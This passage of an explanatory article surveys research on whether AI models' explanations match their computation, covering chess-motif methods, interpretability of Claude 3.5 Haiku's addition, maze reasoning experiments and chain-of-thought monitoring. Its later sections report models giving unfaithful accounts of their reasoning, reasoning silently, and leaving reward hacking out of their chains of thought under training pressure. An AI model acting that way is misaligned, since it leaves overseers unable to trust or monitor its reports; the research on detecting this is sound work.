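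Boards that follow different moves also differ in many accidental ways, so the researchers added eight nearby negatives. These follow a good continuation almost to the end, when a weaker move loses the advantage. They look much like the positives, and the model never saw any of them. A motif's score is its accuracy on whichever of the three groups it handles worst. Here are two motifs with invented counts:

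| Motif | Positives right | Negatives right | Nearby negatives right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black has a pawn on d6 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0% |
| The opponent's rook has no safe move | 7 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 75% |

When the researchers simply asked the models for motifs, most answers were like the one in the first row. One motif from Anthropic's Opus 5 required only that each side have a queen and at least one rook. It fitted the examples the model had seen, but also every nearby negative.

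### Collecting motifs before explaining a move

In Press and Golubev's own method, BinProp, the language model first builds up a collection of general motifs. The researchers gathered 100,000 positions where the player to move is clearly better, according to Stockfish, and 100,000 where that player is clearly worse. The program then repeats these steps 100 times:

1. The language model proposes a motif.
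2. The program measures how often the motif holds in each set. "Ahead in material" holds in 61.5 per cent of the better positions and 5.5 per cent of the worse ones, a gap of 56 points.
3. The program keeps the motif if the gap is more than 1 point. If the motif largely overlaps with one already in the collection, it gets in only by having the larger gap, and it then replaces the older one.
4. The model receives the result and tries again.

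To explain a particular move, the program picks up to three motifs that have a large gap and also fit the eight example positions. The table shows average scores for five of the eight models:

| Model | Simply asked | With BinProp |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3.1% | 29.6% |
| Opus 5 | 4.9% | 29.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.5% | 25.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 17.3% | 21.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.2% | 20.5% |

All eight models improved, though for DeepSeek-V4-Pro the gain could be due to chance. The method also helped all eight in Go. In draughts it helped seven, but Fable 5's score fell from 35.5 to 24.1 per cent.

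In shorter runs, three of the four models tested did better when they proposed each motif without seeing earlier ones or any feedback. The method may therefore help mostly because it tests many motifs on many positions, and less because the model learns from its mistakes.

All the models also scored below the average of about 35 per cent that a program would get by returning true or false at random for each board. Motifs can do worse than random because the boards in a group resemble each other, so a motif that misses the relevant idea tends to be wrong about the whole group and score zero. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing methods than for judging how good an explanation is. They do seem to measure some chess knowledge, though. Simple position evaluators built from ten motifs each agreed with Stockfish more often when their motifs had higher scores (a correlation of 0.66).

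### Do the motifs explain the engine?

Fifteen titled chess players compared pairs of explanations, one from BinProp and one from the same model without it, and chose which better explained why a position was good. They chose BinProp's in 59.9 per cent of 232 judgements. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 48.5 to 70.9 per cent, so the players may have had no real preference. On questions where all the players agreed, the figure was 74.6 per cent, but the interval was wider, from 48.4 to 94.7 per cent. Two players who judged the same pair agreed only 63 per cent of the time.

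The programs produce the scores, but the players read explanations in sentences. A script first records the facts that made a motif true on the board, such as which squares a bishop attacks. A language model then rewrites these facts as readable text, and another script checks the piece locations and material counts. Players need these details because many motifs combine several ideas. One of Fable 5's motifs can be true because of a profitable capture, a weak enemy pawn, an advanced passed pawn or an attack on the king, so its name alone doesn't tell the player what to look for.

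Press and Golubev state that their score measures how well motifs separate good positions from bad ones, "not whether they reproduce the engine's internal reasoning". BinProp uses Stockfish's moves and evaluations but not its internal workings, so, like the search for missing preconditions, it would give the same explanation for any engine with the same preferences.

They found three motifs that hold in the continuation after AlphaGo's 37th move against Lee Sedol, but not in the continuations after three alternative moves. Another program, KataGo, supplied the alternatives and evaluated the moves. The motifs may well describe what is good about the move, but AlphaGo played no part in the analysis and could have chosen the move for other reasons.

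An explanation can also start from a network's activations. In 2025, Kim and others built a system that uses probes to read 21 chess concepts from Leela Chess Zero and gives the five most relevant to a language model, which writes a commentary. The system scored 5.1 per cent in Press and Golubev's test. In one position, its commentary mentioned a knight in the centre, whereas BinProp combined material, king safety and attacking pressure. The test gives no credit for naming something the network represents, so a low score doesn't show that the commentary is wrong about Leela.

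### A chess model that explains its own moves

In *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) built QUEEN, a model that chooses a move and writes the reason for it. QUEEN joins Leela's network to a small language model through extra layers, which let the language model read Leela's activations as it writes. At first they trained only these layers and some new symbols for pieces and squares. The training questions had answers that a program could check, such as which pieces would attack a square after a given sequence of moves.

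The model then learned to write explanations from 15,000 examples by GPT-5.6 Sol, and improved them over seven rounds:

1. The model explains a position and names three promising moves.
2. It explains the position that each of these moves leads to.
3. Another language model combines the three explanations into one that recommends the best move and describes what is wrong with the others.
4. After filtering out explanations that lead to worse moves, the researchers train the model to write the combined explanation directly from the original position.

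| | QUEEN | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated playing strength (Elo) | 2697 | 2201 | 2071 |
| First move is not a mistake | 97.1% | 89.0% | 86.8% |
| Whole predicted line has no mistakes | 66.6% | 63.0% | 61.5% |
| Use of chess concepts, out of 5 | 2.76 | 3.30 | 3.61 |

(The second and third rows are for 1,000 positions from ordinary human games.)

A model that chooses strong chess moves may still give inaccurate reasons for them. QUEEN is nearly as strong as a typical grandmaster, but it was worse than the two general models at using concepts such as forks and pins correctly. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that if the model describes a fork that isn't there, the error can remain after the combining step and enter the next round's training examples. GPT-5.6 Sol rated the use of concepts and may have favoured its own style, though it also rated Gemini above QUEEN.

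The researchers also checked whether QUEEN merely copies Leela's move and makes up an explanation for it. QUEEN chose a different move from Leela in 538 of 1,000 positions with at least five moves of nearly equal value, which is good evidence against simple copying. But QUEEN could still choose a move in its own way and then write a reason unrelated to the choice.

The training gives some reason to suspect this. The combined explanations describe an actual comparison, since the model had examined the position after each of the three moves. The trained model produces the same kind of text without examining those positions one by one. It may make a similar comparison internally, or it may have learned which moves and reasons tend to go with a position.

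### How a model adds and how it describes adding

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey and others at Anthropic, reports a clearer mismatch in the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used a method related to sparse autoencoders to find features inside the model, then traced how those features affect each other and the output.

To add 36 and 59, the model uses two paths at once. One estimates the sum at around 92, and the other uses the 6 and the 9 to work out that the last digit is 5. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. But when asked how it got the answer, the model describes the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1, and then add the tens.

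That explanation is accurate about the task, because carrying the 1 does give 95, but it doesn't describe how the model computed the answer. The mismatch isn't very surprising, since the model was trained on many of people's descriptions of addition and can repeat them whether or not it adds that way itself. Anthropic raises the more general worry that a model writing out its steps might be "fabricating a plausible argument for a foregone conclusion".

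Self-explanations can also be right. When the same model names the capital of the state containing Dallas, it represents "Texas" internally before answering "Austin", and the researchers could manipulate that step. The explanation "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin" would therefore match at least part of the computation. The model also plans its rhymes before writing a line of verse, so if it said it used an odd phrase to reach the rhyme, that could well be true.

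The explanations of addition and of the capital are equally fluent, and their wording doesn't show which one to believe. The researchers could tell only by looking inside the model.

### Do the written steps have to be valid?

The model described how it did the addition after giving the answer, so the description could not have influenced the answer. Many newer models write out their reasoning first, in a text called a chain of thought. This text becomes part of the model's input as it continues, so it can affect the answer. But that effect may not depend on what the text means to a reader.

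Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested this with mazes, where a program can check every step. They trained small language models from scratch to write out the steps of A\*, a standard search algorithm, and then give a route through a 30-by-30 grid. A\* repeatedly explores the cell with the lowest total of steps taken from the start and estimated distance to the goal. For example, it explores a cell three steps from the start and about five from the goal, a total of 8, before a cell with a total of 10.

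The researchers trained some models on the correct steps for each maze and others on steps swapped between mazes, which looked right but belonged to a different problem. They trained a third group on routes alone.

| Training examples | Correct routes | Valid steps, where the route was correct |
|---|---|---|
| Routes only | 10.0% | – |
| Routes with the right steps | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Routes with steps from another maze | 83.3% | 0% |

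Writing steps helped the models greatly, even when the steps were not about the maze they were solving. In another version of the experiment, the models trained on one type of maze and were tested on unfamiliar, cave-like ones. Models trained with the correct steps solved 62.1 per cent of these, while those trained with swapped steps solved 95.4 per cent.

It isn't clear why irrelevant steps help. One clue is that swapping a small share of the steps made the models worse, but swapping all of them did not. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistency matters more than meaning.

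Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct routes didn't reliably make the steps more valid. In one model, the share of correct routes rose from 56.2 to 89.1 per cent, while the share of those routes with valid steps fell from 81.1 to 43.4 per cent. In another, the share with valid steps stayed at around 97 or 98 per cent. Kambhampati and colleagues don't find this surprising, since the reward in most training of this kind doesn't depend on the content of the steps.

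The study gives good evidence that written steps can help even when they don't make sense. It gives less evidence about whether a model uses the sensible steps it writes. The validity test is very strict, because one wrong step among thousands of tokens makes the whole sequence invalid, even if the other steps guided the route. Valid steps could also have no influence on the answer. To test whether they do, a researcher has to change a step and see whether the route changes.

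These models are also small and were trained only on mazes. The researchers report largely similar results for a larger model already trained on ordinary text. Even so, training on human writing gives a model a stronger push to use "the door is locked" in its usual sense than maze training gives a model to match its steps to the right maze.

### Reasoning that never reaches the page

A model's written steps may omit part of its reasoning, even when they are sensible and the model uses them. The "Texas" step took place inside the network without appearing in the text, and newer models can do more reasoning this way. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang, Low and colleagues, examines what makes models better at solving problems without writing out steps first.

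Wang and colleagues found that models with lower perplexity after their initial training are better at reasoning without writing out the steps, and that some changes to the architecture also help. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token in a text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among ten equally likely tokens. The researchers call their measures imperfect, but conclude that reading a model's chain of thought will reveal less as models become more intelligent.

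draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the link with perplexity and discusses looped transformers, a type of network that passes its activations through the same layers several times, like the one that formed plans in Sokoban. Extra passes give a network more room to work things out before it produces any text or action.

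According to OpenAI's documentation for its model Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, Astra's chain of thought contains less information about its misbehaviour than earlier models' chains of thought did about theirs.

If a language model can reason silently, readers can't assume that a step missing from its written reasoning was also missing from the computation, though what it wrote may still be true.

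### When written reasoning is informative

Written reasoning can help people predict what a model will do even when it doesn't describe how the model decides. Suppose that whenever the yellow lamp is lit, it makes the delivery robot write "the door is locked, so I need the key" and reach for the key. Anyone who reads the sentence will correctly predict that the robot will take the key, even though the lock doesn't affect what the robot does.

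There is good evidence that chains of thought are informative in this sense. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading them can reveal misbehaviour far more effectively than looking only at a model's actions and outputs. Longer reasoning also tends to reveal more. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, calls this kind of monitoring promising but imperfect and possibly fragile.

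A model's written reasoning is more likely to contain the important steps when the model needs that text to reach an answer. An ordinary transformer, the type of network behind most language models, passes each token through a fixed number of layers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that such a network can't carry out a long sequence of reasoning unless it writes some of it down. The model can compute 36 + 59 within its layers, so it doesn't need to write out the carrying of the 1. A long proof takes more steps than the layers allow, so the model has to write down some intermediate results. But needing the text doesn't guarantee that it contains the important steps. The maze models also needed their written steps, and a reader would have learned nothing about the maze from the swapped ones.

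Training that puts pressure on a model's written reasoning may also make that reasoning less informative. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a small experiment from Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon that looked at reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task as intended. When training put pressure on the chain of thought, the share of such cases that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run without this pressure, the share stayed about the same, so the pressure probably caused the rise. OpenAI also expects enough pressure of this kind to make the reasoning less informative, though it found no clear loss after accidentally grading the reasoning of several of its own models.

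Training can have the opposite effect if it rewards something else. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a method that trains models to preserve information about their output in the chain of thought. On three benchmarks, this made the models' behaviour easier to predict from their reasoning. It also made reasoning that affects the output more common, which is closer to accuracy about the computation. But an explanation can predict the output well without describing the computation accurately. The robot's sentence about the lock, for example, would predict its action perfectly in any building where the lamp is lit.
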